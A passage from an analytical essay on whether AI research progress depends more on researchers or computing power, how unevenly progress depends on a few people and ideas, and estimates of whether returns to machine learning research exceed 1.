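This is a Cobb–Douglas function, so σ is 1. The exponents are Greenblatt's judgement, and he also finds 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute, or the reverse, somewhat plausible. If staff worked four times as fast with the same compute, algorithmic progress would be about 2.1 times as fast with his preferred exponents. With a labour exponent of 0.7 it would be 2.6 times as fast, and with 0.3, 1.5 times. He expects the formula to hold for increases of up to about 30-fold and is less sure beyond that.

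"Labour" in this formula means how fast the existing staff work. Greenblatt considers a fourfold increase in headcount much less useful than a fourfold increase in speed. A larger team has to divide its work and coordinate, while a faster one can finish each step sooner. The formula would therefore overstate the benefit of mass hiring.

The spending evidence suggests a lower weight on labour than Greenblatt uses. If staff account for about a third of development costs and computing for nearly all the rest, labour's elasticity under the cost-share rule is about 0.33, close to the low end of his range. His higher figure could still be right for research alone, because development costs also include final training runs.

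The formula also changes how fast research effort appears to grow. If a lab doubles its labour and triples its experimental compute in a year, effort rises 2.4-fold. An analyst who counted only people would record a doubling and, using the steady-growth formula, would overestimate r by about a quarter.

A lab that gained more research labour would probably buy more compute as well. With Greenblatt's exponents, quadrupling both makes progress four times as fast, almost double the speedup from quadrupling labour alone. Tadepalli therefore argues that additional compute caused much of the recent acceleration that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes mostly to AI.

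### People or computing power?

The best-known argument for the importance of computing power is "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Using examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, Sutton argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the subject. Sutton was warning researchers about which ideas to pursue. The essay does not show that researchers matter little, because they still had to invent the transformer, the kind of general method Sutton had in mind.

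Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. But he also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible if labs use most of their compute to find better algorithms. The resulting gains would then count as algorithmic progress, even though they came largely from compute.

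Others go further and argue that much algorithmic progress could not have happened without more compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites experiments that compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design for language models. In training runs of about 10^15 operations, switching from the LSTM to the transformer was equivalent to having about six times as much compute. The gain rose to 28 times at 10^17 operations, and to an extrapolated 91 times at the scale Google used when it introduced the transformer in 2017. If training runs had stayed at 10^15 operations, the transformer would have looked about 15 times less valuable.

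Davidson accepts that this weakens the case for runaway progress on a fixed stock of chips, but expects the effect to be small. If an analyst tests algorithms from 2017 and 2026 on a run of today's size, the measured gain includes all the value that larger runs added to the new algorithms in between. A company that measures its progress every few months compares algorithms at nearly the same scale, so growth in compute inflates the result much less. Davidson thinks companies do this, but he is guessing about their private practice and asks them to publish the data.

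The extreme version of the compute view leaves out researchers. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that experimental compute alone drives algorithmic progress, partly to keep their model simple. In their model, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of "time horizon", the length of the tasks an AI system can complete. They checked part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, which each include AI systems of several sizes trained with the same methods. Time horizon rose fairly steadily with training compute, as the model predicts.

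This check supports the link between training compute and capability, but it cannot show where better methods come from. The historical record is also of little help, because Whitfill, Snodin and Becker get the same prediction when they add researchers to the equation, as long as researchers and compute grow at similar rates.

### What researchers report

METR interviewed Anthropic staff for its assessment, and Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an article written by an AI model, relays some of their remarks. One researcher reported being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". Another described how people can "spam 10 ideas" and see what works. If these remarks are typical, AI tools have removed much of the delay between proposing an idea and testing it, and more ideas now compete for the same chips.

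METR nevertheless expected no serious shortage of experimental compute at Anthropic over the following 12 months, according to Barlark. Tadepalli's explanation is that Anthropic can buy more. Researchers may therefore feel short of compute every day even though the shortage does not slow the company's progress much, because managers buy more as demand rises.

A few remarks are not enough to estimate an elasticity. Greenblatt favours asking well-informed employees precise questions, such as how much faster everyone would have to work to make up for losing all AI assistance. In a survey, employees could also estimate how much progress their lab would lose with less computing power or fewer colleagues.

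The size of the imagined cut would matter a great deal. With equal starting shares, halving a lab's compute would reduce its research effort by 27 percent if σ is 2.58 and by 33 percent if σ is 0.5. Few employees could judge such a small difference. Cutting compute to a tenth would reduce effort by 54 or 82 percent, respectively, a much easier difference to notice. But labs would rarely have experienced such a deep cut, so the answers would be partly guesswork.

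The dispute matters for policy. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies disclose how they use their chips and move many of them from improving capabilities to safety research and serving customers. They roughly estimate that capping compute for capabilities at 15 percent, starting in January 2027, would delay runaway AI progress by a year. The more labs could make up for the lost experiments with more or better researchers, the shorter the delay would be.

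## How unevenly progress depends on a few people and a few ideas

Research output is heavy-tailed, meaning a small share of people or ideas accounts for a large share of the total. A lab might therefore gain little from doubling its staff, yet fall behind after losing one person. The formulas for combining researchers with computing power don't account for this, because they treat all researchers as equally productive.

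### How much researchers differ

In 1926 Alfred Lotka, an American mathematician, observed that the number of authors who write n papers is roughly proportional to 1/n². Suppose 10,000 authors in a field write only one paper each. By Lotka's law, 2,500 authors write two papers, 1,111 write three, 100 write ten and one writes 100. If nobody writes more than 100, the field has about 16,350 authors and 51,900 papers. The 6 percent of authors with ten or more papers write 45 percent of the papers, while the 61 percent with a single paper write 19 percent.

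Computing research looks similar. *Cultural Differences and Perverse Incentives in Science Create a Bad Mix* (2025) applied Lotka's law to several computing conferences and found a small group of authors who published more often than chance would explain. Citations have also become more concentrated. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) measured this across 7.2 million computer science papers using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every paper receives the same number of citations and 1 if one paper receives them all. The coefficient rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 after 2017, the year the transformer was introduced. But it measures inequality among papers, and the most-cited papers of different years may have different authors.

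Physics offers better evidence about individuals. *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) followed 2,887 physicists with careers of at least 20 years and counted the citations each paper received in its first ten years. Only 5 percent wrote a paper with 200 citations or more. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between.

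To separate ability from luck, Sinatra and colleagues used a simple model:

citations = Q × p

Each scientist has a number, Q, that stays roughly constant through a career, and p is the luck of the project, drawn anew for every paper. On a logarithmic scale, p has a variance of 0.93 and Q has a variance of 0.21, so luck accounts for about 82 percent of the variation between papers. A physicist in the top 1 percent by Q can expect a typical paper to get about 2.9 times as many citations as one by the median physicist.

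The gap is wider for a scientist's best paper. According to the model, a scientist with a Q of 1.2 who writes 100 papers can expect the best one to get about 30 citations, compared with 250 for a scientist with a Q of 10. Writing twice as many papers would add about seven citations to the first scientist's best paper and more than 50 to the second's.

Even Q may exaggerate differences in ability. Scientists often find papers through other papers' reference lists, so a paper that already has many citations tends to collect more. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) argues that the same people could keep succeeding without any differences in talent, using a model in which authors pick some papers at random and copy part of their references. Teamwork also complicates the measure, because every coauthor gets credit for the same paper. Sinatra and colleagues repeated their analysis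 with credit divided among coauthors, and their model still fitted after small changes.

The physics data don't show how much of a scientist's Q comes from their university or training. This matters more in AI, where access to computing power varies widely. A researcher who joins a company with 29 times as much computing power may start to write more influential papers without having become a better researcher. On the other hand, the physics sample leaves out people who gave up research early, so the differences among everyone who starts a career are probably larger.

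### When a leading scientist dies

Sudden deaths provide better evidence of a scientist's effect on others, because they are unrelated to how well the work was going. In *Superstar Extinction* (2008), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang studied 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active. They compared each scientist's coauthors with similar researchers whose eminent coauthors had survived. After a death, the coauthors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. The scientists who died had an average of 47 coauthors in the data, so each death led to the loss of two to four coauthors' worth of output, in addition to the scientist's own.

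Coauthors who worked on topics similar to the star's lost the most. Coauthors of stars who were well connected to the main funding agency did no worse than others, which suggests that losing the star's ideas hurt coauthors more than losing the star's influence.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined the fields of 452 life scientists who died during active careers. According to PBS, collaborators published about 40 percent fewer papers after a death, while other scientists published 8 percent more. Within five years these outsiders had fully made up for the decline in the field, and their papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. The 40 percent fall is much larger than the 5 to 8 percent in the earlier study, probably because it covers only papers in the dead scientist's field, and collaborators could move to other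 subjects.

Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they were reluctant to compete with a leading figure. The study found little sign that stars had used journals or funding committees to keep them out. A star can therefore be very valuable to colleagues and still be replaceable for the field, or even hold it back.

Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying these results to sciences with a different structure. Most life scientists work in small, fairly independent fields that a newcomer can enter with an ordinary laboratory. An outsider replacing a leading researcher at a frontier AI lab would need a great deal of computing power, so the gap might take longer to fill. But AI researchers who leave a lab usually join another one and take their ideas with them, so the field loses much less than it would if they died.

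### What a researcher is worth to a lab

In mid-2025 Meta tried to catch up with its rivals by hiring their researchers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) compares this with median pay of $17.1 million for the chief executives of large American companies. According to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, the Meta executive Andrew Bosworth told employees that $100 million was the total pay offered to some recruits, not a signing bonus.

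Fortune (2025) reports that Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on language models, received a package worth more than $200 million. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* puts the largest packages at $300 million over four years. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, turned down an offer worth up to $1.5 billion, then joined Meta a few months later for undisclosed pay. The $1.5 billion figure depended on the maximum bonuses and a strong rise in Meta's shares, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed in 凤凰网科技's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026).

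These sums are far out of proportion to the differences among physicists, but the size of a lab's budget can explain much of the gap. If a lab spends $10 billion a year on computing power and one researcher's judgement makes that spending 1 percent more productive, the researcher is worth $100 million a year to the lab. At a lab that spends $10 million a year, the same improvement would be worth $100,000. High pay is therefore good evidence that research decisions affect a lot of spending at these labs, and weaker evidence that some researchers are hundreds of times as able as others.

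A recruit may also know methods that a rival has kept secret. That knowledge is valuable to the new employer but adds nothing to what the field as a whole knows. Very high pay also inflates Bloom and colleagues' measure of research effort, which divides research spending by a standard wage. If that wage is $200,000, one researcher paid $100 million counts as 500 people.

Several of the people Meta hired soon left. Fortune (2025) reported in June that Jiahui Yu was one of four researchers joining from OpenAI. Yu announced his departure in August 2026, after about 14 months, and Pang has also left, according to *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (智东西, 2026). Tulloch's departure became public in September. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he had waited until Meta launched its Muse models and assistant. Meanwhile, Luke Metz joined Meta after working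 at Thinking Machines Lab and then OpenAI (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*).

The new teams produced results before these departures. Yu's team released a reasoning model, Muse Spark, and image and video models, and Meta's models became competitive again. This fits the view that a few people can change how well a lab does. But Meta also invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and dissolved the team behind its earlier Llama models. The Next Web (2026) reports that Meta also cut about 600 AI jobs in October 2025. With so many changes at once, we cannot tell from Meta's recovery how much any one recruit contributed.

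### The ideas behind cheaper training

Progress in language models may depend on few people and even fewer ideas. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify which ideas produced this gain.

The researchers first took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computing power the model needed to predict text equally well. They tested five kinds of component, including the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training) and the method for representing each word's position in the text. Most of the newer components improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two.

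The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, gives a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, but when Gundlach and colleagues combined all the changes in one model, the improvement was only 7.9-fold. Adding estimates from other research for better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces and mixture-of-experts designs raises the total to about 76-fold, leaving a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

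They then tested whether some ideas become more valuable in larger training runs. They trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and tracked how prediction error fell as computing power rose. Because nobody can predict text perfectly, they subtracted an estimate of the unavoidable error. With ten times the computing power, the rest of the error fell by about 19 percent for the modern transformer and 14 percent for the LSTM. A transformer with several components from 2017 improved almost as fast as the modern one, at just over 18 percent.

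The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. It is 7.9-fold at a fairly high error, 29-fold at a lower error, and an extrapolated 77-fold at the computing power typical of notable models in 2017.

The second large gain came from better balancing the size of a model against the amount of text it learns from. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most additional computing power for larger models. With 100 times the computing power, a lab following their advice would make its model about 29 times as large and use only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 the paper that introduced the Chinchilla model found that model size and text should grow equally, in this case by a factor of ten each. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of this change from published formulas, without training new models, and found that it also grows with scale.

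At the computing power typical of notable models in 2023, the total gain comes to 3,360-fold, or 11.7 doublings. Because gains from different ideas multiply, the table divides the credit by doublings:

| Change | Efficiency gain | Doublings | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 8.5 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold | 1.9 | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6-fold | 1.4 | 12% |

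The two largest ideas account for 88 percent of the gain, but the exact figures are uncertain. The estimate extrapolates from small experiments to training runs about 100,000 times as large. If the measured difference between transformers and LSTMs in how fast errors fall were wrong by 25 percent, the total gain could range from 485-fold to about 35,900-fold, even with the small-scale results held fixed. LSTMs might also have done better with more careful tuning, since researchers have spent years learning how to train transformers well. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two ideas still accounted for most of the gain under every variation they tried.

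### Better data

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested the effect of training data from 2019 to 2025, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test themselves. For each year, they took a published recipe for building and training a model, and a public collection of text. They trained models with different combinations of recipe and text, then gave them ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions.

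For training runs of 10^19 operations, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better models 3.7 times. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient, with data responsible for roughly two thirds of the doublings in efficiency. The 2019 text came from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025, public collections drew on far more of the web, and their creators used trained programs to select the text that most improved a model's performance.

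This result does not rule out a dominant role for the transformer, because the comparison starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer. The result may also not hold for frontier models. Patel and Han point out that small models benefit greatly from carefully selected text because they have little capacity, while large models can learn from almost anything useful. Strict selection can even hurt a large model if it leaves so little text that the model must be trained on the same pages dozens of times. They did not test artificial training data, which labs use widely.

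Patel and Han also caution against concluding that work on models mattered less. Much of it kept large training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Such an improvement may save no computing power in a small test, yet a lab could not train its largest models without it.

### A few large ideas or many small ones

The case that progress depends on a few large ideas is strongest for the period that includes the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues' total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate they set out to explain. But even if small improvements they had missed made up the whole gap, the share of the two largest ideas would still be 72 percent, down from 88 percent.

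How concentrated progress appears depends on whether the transformer counts as a single idea. Its designers combined several existing techniques, including attention, which earlier translation systems had used to pick out the relevant words in a sentence. Counting these techniques separately would make progress look more gradual. The transformer's value at large scale also depended partly on later work that kept large runs stable, which a measure of efficiency barely reflects.

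Since 2019, more of the measured progress has come from steady work such as collecting and filtering text. This work involves many decisions that a team can test one by one, so a larger workforce can do more of it. Additional researchers are less certain to produce another advance like the transformer. Eight people wrote the 2017 paper that introduced it, at a time when thousands were working on neural networks.

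### What ten times more researchers add

Suppose that each of 1,000 researchers has one idea a year, with its value drawn at random, and that the field's progress depends only on the best one. With 10,000 researchers, the best idea would probably be better, but how much better depends on the distribution of values.

If the value of ideas varies as physicists' citations do in the model of Sinatra and colleagues, its logarithm has a standard deviation of about 1.07. The best of 1,000 ideas typically has a log value 3.20 standard deviations above average, and the best of 10,000 is 3.81 above. Ten times as many researchers would therefore find a best idea about 1.9 times as valuable (e^(0.61 × 1.07) ≈ 1.9).

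The table repeats the calculation for other distributions, and for a case in which the 9,000 new researchers' ideas are worth half as much on average:

| How the value of ideas varies | Best idea, new researchers equally able | Best idea, new researchers half as able |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, with a standard deviation of 15% of the mean | 1.06 times | No change |
| Like physicists' citations | 1.9 times | 1.2 times |
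| Power law: ideas twice as valuable are a quarter as common | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| Power law: ideas twice as valuable are half as common | 10 times | 5.5 times |

In the last row, which has the same kind of tail as Lotka's law, the best idea improves as much as the total value of all ideas. If a year's progress is proportional to its best idea, λ in Jones's equation is 1 for this row, so progress speeds up in proportion to the workforce. For the citation-like distribution, λ is only about 0.28. Heavier tails make additional researchers more valuable because each has a better chance of finding something far beyond what the field already has.

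Weaker recruits reduce the gain by a larger share when ideas vary less. If ideas vary the way citations do, halving the new researchers' ability cuts the gain from 92 percent to about 18 percent. Ekerdt and Wu's estimates for American research as a whole suggest that rapid growth can lower average ability by this much. But researchers who move into AI from other parts of computer science do not look weak. Lu and colleagues found that those most likely to switch were in mid-career and had published more than about 82 percent of their peers. Their data do not cover new graduates, who may be a large share of recruits.

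The calculation also assumes that researchers search independently. Lu and colleagues found that the topics of computer science papers became more concentrated after 2017, and they argue that each breakthrough draws so many people to one approach that the field loses the variety it needs for the next breakthrough. They use the nouns in abstracts as a crude measure of ideas, and they accept that the period since 2022 is too short for firm conclusions. Suppose crowding meant that 10,000 researchers explored only three times as many distinct ideas as 1,000 did. If the quality of ideas is distributed like citations, the larger group's best idea would then be 1.4 times as good as the smaller group's, instead of 1.9 times.

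Finally, somebody has to recognise the best idea. Lu and colleagues analysed 73,089 reviews and found that reviewers' average confidence in their judgements fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025. Researchers who rely on small experiments can also underestimate an idea that helps mainly at large scale.

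## Whether research productivity in machine learning is falling

Research productivity in machine learning is almost certainly falling fast. In the central figures of a recent economic model of AI progress, algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year. If those figures are right, the growth rate of efficiency stays the same while the effort behind it triples, so research productivity falls by two thirds a year. For computer chips, it fell by about 7 percent a year.

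Productivity would stay constant only if the growth rate tripled each year, and no estimate shows growth accelerating nearly that fast. For example, a field that made training three times as efficient in one year would have to improve efficiency 27-fold the next year and nearly 20,000-fold the year after.

Most of this fall reflects how fast the field has expanded. Studies of machine learning have therefore tried to find out whether β is above zero, which would mean that ideas are getting harder to find, and whether r, the return to research, is above 1.

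### Benchmarks, team sizes and references

Tamay Besiroglu, who later worked at Epoch AI, made an early attempt to study whether research productivity in machine learning was falling in a 2020 dissertation. It covered 93 benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) and used publication data to measure research effort.

Benchmark scores are hard to use for this purpose because Jones's equation requires a measure of technology that would eventually grow exponentially if effort did. Erdil and colleagues point out that it may be unclear whether a raw series, its logarithm or its exponential meets that requirement. If a program's accuracy rises from 90 to 95 percent, for example, that is an improvement of less than 6 percent in accuracy, but the error rate has halved. For the same growth in effort, an analyst using error rates would get an r about 13 times as high as one using accuracy.

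Another approach is to look for signs of a growing "burden of knowledge", such as larger teams and longer reference lists. *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?* (Charlie Harrison, 2024) measures the average team size and number of references in AI papers from 1983 to 2023. It uses 5,186 papers from 12 long-established journals and conferences, whose standards should have changed fairly little, and 1,422 prominent papers from arXiv. Both measures rose in both groups, and rose faster on arXiv.

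Longer reference lists and larger teams are weak evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. Reviewers may now expect longer reference lists, and students under pressure to publish may collaborate to get their names on more papers. Team size can also fall for unrelated reasons, as it did in mathematics in 2026. Similar studies of mathematics and economics checked whether researchers now publish their first paper at a later age, but Harrison did not, and later described the result as a small addition to what other fields had already suggested.

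### Estimates of r for five kinds of software

Erdil and colleagues estimated r itself. Their best data came from the chess program Stockfish, for which they had about 255 measurements of efficiency between 2013 and 2024 and a daily count of the tests its developers ran. Fitting Jones's equation to the whole record gave a β of about 0.48 and a λ of about 0.39, and therefore an r of about 0.83. At that λ, doubling the amount of testing speeds up progress by only 31 percent.

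For four other kinds of software, they had only one number each, the average rate at which efficiency had improved over a period of four to 21 years. They measured effort by the number of people who had written papers on each subject, according to OpenAlex. One number cannot determine several unknowns, so they used a Bayesian method. They started with a very wide range of possible values for λ and β, then gave more weight to the combinations that would have produced the observed improvement. Before they added any data, the central 90 percent of values for r ran from 0.03 to 37.5. The table shows how much a single observation narrowed that range.

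| Software | Period | Efficiency growth | r from dividing growth rates | Best estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 2013–24 | 55% a year | 2.4 | 0.83 | About 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 2012–22 | Doubled every 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–19 | Doubled every 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | Doubled every 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
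| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | Doubled every 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

In the reinforcement learning row, efficiency means how little practice a program needs to learn a task, not how little computing power it needs. Linear programming is a standard method for finding the best plan within fixed limits.

Four of the five best estimates of r are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers excludes 1. Under the model, the chance that r is below 1 is between 5 and 25 percent for computer vision and reinforcement learning. The best estimate for chess is below 1, but the difference is not statistically significant.

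These ranges also leave out the largest source of uncertainty, the data on effort. The table implies that the number of authors in computer vision grew about 1.9-fold a year, or nearly 600-fold in ten years, which is implausibly fast for the number of people working on vision. The search covered only papers that OpenAlex classed under both "computer vision" and "deep learning". Deep learning was a small specialism in 2012, so many of the new authors had probably worked on vision for years before they started using it. If the number of people working on vision grew by 20 percent a year instead, dividing the growth rates would give an r of about 5.

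The broader count may not be the right one, since many vision researchers in 2012 were working on methods that neural networks soon replaced. Erdil and colleagues warn more generally that in a young field, a narrow count of researchers starts from a low base and can grow far faster than a broad one, and that with so little data there is no principled way to choose between them. Author counts also miss unpublished company research. If that research now makes up a larger share of the total, the estimates of r are too high.

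The high figure for SAT solvers depends on a rate of progress that is closer to a rough minimum than to a measurement. Erdil and colleagues derived that rate by combining the two-year doubling time of Moore's Law with an earlier paper's finding that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

In the four cases with one observation each, the method allowed only positive values of β, so the results can show how quickly ideas are getting harder to find but not whether they are. The chess result is better evidence that they are, because its estimate of β came from a long record and is about seven standard errors above zero.

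Later work on AI has relied on estimates from the same small group. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that the returns to software research could be high enough for AI progress to accelerate once AI systems do the research. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden modelled how fast and how far such an acceleration might go. They wrote that both studies draw heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. Besiroglu also worked on the survey behind the table, as one of the survey's three authors. Estimates of r above 1 in several of these papers are therefore not independent confirmations.

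### The calculation for frontier AI

Cunningham and colleagues make the most recent estimate, and it takes one line. They apply the steady-growth formula, efficiency growth divided by effort growth, with continuous rates, so a quantity that triples in a year grows at ln 3, or about 1.10:

r = ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1

The threefold gain in efficiency comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which examined how much computing power language models needed to predict text. To estimate growth in research effort, Cunningham and colleagues average the growth in each input, weighted by its share of spending. Staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. They round both to threefold. If researchers and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the average does not depend on their shares of spending, which labs do not publish.

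The answer is exactly 1 because of that rounding. Cunningham and colleagues list several other estimates of efficiency growth, from 1.5-fold a year for small training runs to tenfold for the whole process of building a model. The next table shows the formula's results for those values and an intermediate sixfold gain, at different rates of growth in effort.

| Efficiency gain per year | Effort grows 1.5-fold | Effort grows 2-fold | Effort grows 3-fold | Effort grows 4-fold |
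|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 2.5-fold | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 3-fold | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 3.5-fold | 3.1 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 6-fold | 4.4 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 10-fold | 5.7 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

Each doubling of efficiency takes about 2.4 times as much research as the last if r = 0.8, and about 1.4 times as much if r = 2.1. With research effort growing threefold a year, both values imply rates of efficiency growth within the range of published estimates.

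Some cells in the table make more sense than others, because the efficiency and effort figures should cover the same work. The efficiency estimates of threefold and lower cover only pretraining, while the 3.5-fold and tenfold estimates also include improvements to later stages of training. A lab's researchers and chips work on all of these stages, so dividing pretraining gains alone by the lab's total effort makes r too low. That is a reason to prefer the 3.5-fold and tenfold rows. But the tenfold estimate is among the least certain, since most compute figures for models released after 2024 are guesses.

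The two growth rates should also cover the same years, but Ho and colleagues studied models from 2012 to 2023, while the staff figures start in 2022 or later. Cunningham and colleagues' own figure of 700-fold growth from 2019 to 2026 works out to about 2.5-fold a year. Using that rate instead of the older estimate would give an r of 0.85.

### What counts as effort

Counting people but not computing power makes researchers look more productive than they are, sometimes greatly so. Suppose a lab's research staff grows 1.5-fold a year, its experimental compute grows threefold, and staff account for a third of research spending. Weighted by spending, research inputs then grow about 2.4-fold a year. If efficiency triples every year, r is 1.3. An analyst who counted only staff would get 2.7 and expect far too much from hiring more researchers without buying more chips.

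Labs have also begun to use computing power to run AI systems that write research code. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used this way had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this use out of their calculation because they do not know how much labs spend on it, and because their efficiency figure comes from earlier years. The omission probably mattered little at first. If this use made up 1 percent of spending, growth at OpenAI's pace would raise annual growth in total effort from threefold to about 3.3-fold and lower r from 1 to about 0.92. The omission would matter a great deal if the share were 10 percent.

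### When growth is not steady

The steady-growth formula can fail badly when growth is not steady. For example, if a team's size is fixed, its effort grows by zero percent a year, so any progress would give an infinite r.

The error in less extreme cases depends on whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. In Jones's equation,

proportional change in the growth rate of A = λ × growth rate of effort − β × growth rate of A

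In steady growth the left side is zero, which gives the usual formula. That formula overstates r when progress is slowing, because the left side is then negative, and understates r when progress is speeding up.

Progress in AI may well have sped up. Suppose that efficiency gains climbed from threefold to tenfold a year over two years, while effort tripled each year. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort at the midpoint, when gains were about sixfold, gives an r of 1.6. Taking the acceleration into account gives about 2.5 if λ is 1, and about 5 if λ is 0.5. But the threefold and tenfold estimates cover different parts of the training process, and that difference alone could explain the apparent acceleration.

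Cunningham and colleagues defend the assumption of steady growth by arguing that algorithmic progress has been smooth in the past, and they plan to make an estimate without that assumption. Erdil and colleagues show that the simple formula works best when λ is large and effort has risen continuously. λ was small in the Stockfish data, which helps explain the formula's large error there.

### Two lines that both go up

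Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both risen for more than a decade, so dividing one growth rate by the other will give a positive r even if the researchers contributed nothing to the efficiency gains.

As a minimal check, Erdil and colleagues tested whether a model with research effort explains the American productivity data used by Bloom and colleagues better than a model without it. If effort had no effect, a fit at least as good would still occur about 13 percent of the time, which is too often to rule out chance. They conclude that anyone who believes research drove American productivity growth must have other reasons. Most people do, but the result makes precise estimates of r harder to defend.

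Stockfish passed the check, with a probability of only 0.4 percent. The model that included effort also predicted the last fifth of the record slightly better than the model without it. Even here, the direction of causation is uncertain, because volunteers may run more tests when a promising idea appears. Settling this would require something that changed the amount of testing for reasons unrelated to the program's prospects, which Erdil and colleagues looked for but did not find.

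The check is impossible for computer vision and the other subjects with only one observation. It would be possible for language models if labs published their efficiency gains and research inputs every few months, especially if some of those inputs had risen and fallen.

### Ideas that pay off only at large scale

Estimates of r also depend on the size of the training runs used to measure efficiency, because the most valuable ideas that Gundlach and colleagues studied help much more in large runs than in small ones. A lab whose computing power stopped growing could not expect to repeat gains that came partly from larger runs.

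An appendix by Cunningham and colleagues shows how far this could go. The usual method treats capability as A × T, where T is training compute, so better algorithms help equally at any scale. They contrast this with an extreme alternative:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to exploit them. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it to 1,000 adds nothing more. An r estimated while compute was growing would then be useless for predicting what happens when compute stops growing.

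Davidson expects the necessary correction to r to be small and illustrates it with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 operations and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, so the efficiency gain appears to be 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company should instead train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 operations. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that model, the gain at constant scale is 2.5-fold.

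The correction is modest because compute grew only threefold between the two models, but it matters when r is close to 1. With effort growing threefold a year, a 3.3-fold efficiency gain gives an r of 1.10, and a 2.5-fold gain gives 0.83. In this illustrative example, an effect that Davidson reasonably calls small moves r from above 1 to below it. If efficiency gains are really tenfold a year, the same proportional correction would lower r from 2.1 to 1.6, and the conclusion would still hold.

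The correction could also be too large. Labs may have found ideas that work at large scale because they were planning larger runs and had the compute to test them. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would have more reason to look for ideas that improve small runs, as academic groups already do. Cunningham and colleagues raise this possibility, though nobody knows how many such ideas exist.

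### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Percentage gains in machine learning are probably getting harder to achieve. Research effort has multiplied while the growth rate of efficiency has at most risen modestly, so either β is above zero or additional effort contributes much less than proportionally. The chess record directly supports a positive β. For frontier AI, the case for a positive β is weaker than the size of the fall in productivity might suggest. If efficiency gains did rise from threefold to tenfold a year while effort grew ninefold, duplicated work could explain the whole fall, with β at zero and λ at about 0.34, slightly below the 0.39 estimated for Stockfish.

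Experiments may also have become more expensive without ideas becoming harder to find, if researchers need to run larger tests as released models get larger. Spending would then overstate the growth in research effort, and some of the apparent difficulty of finding ideas would be the cost of testing them.

### Is r above 1?

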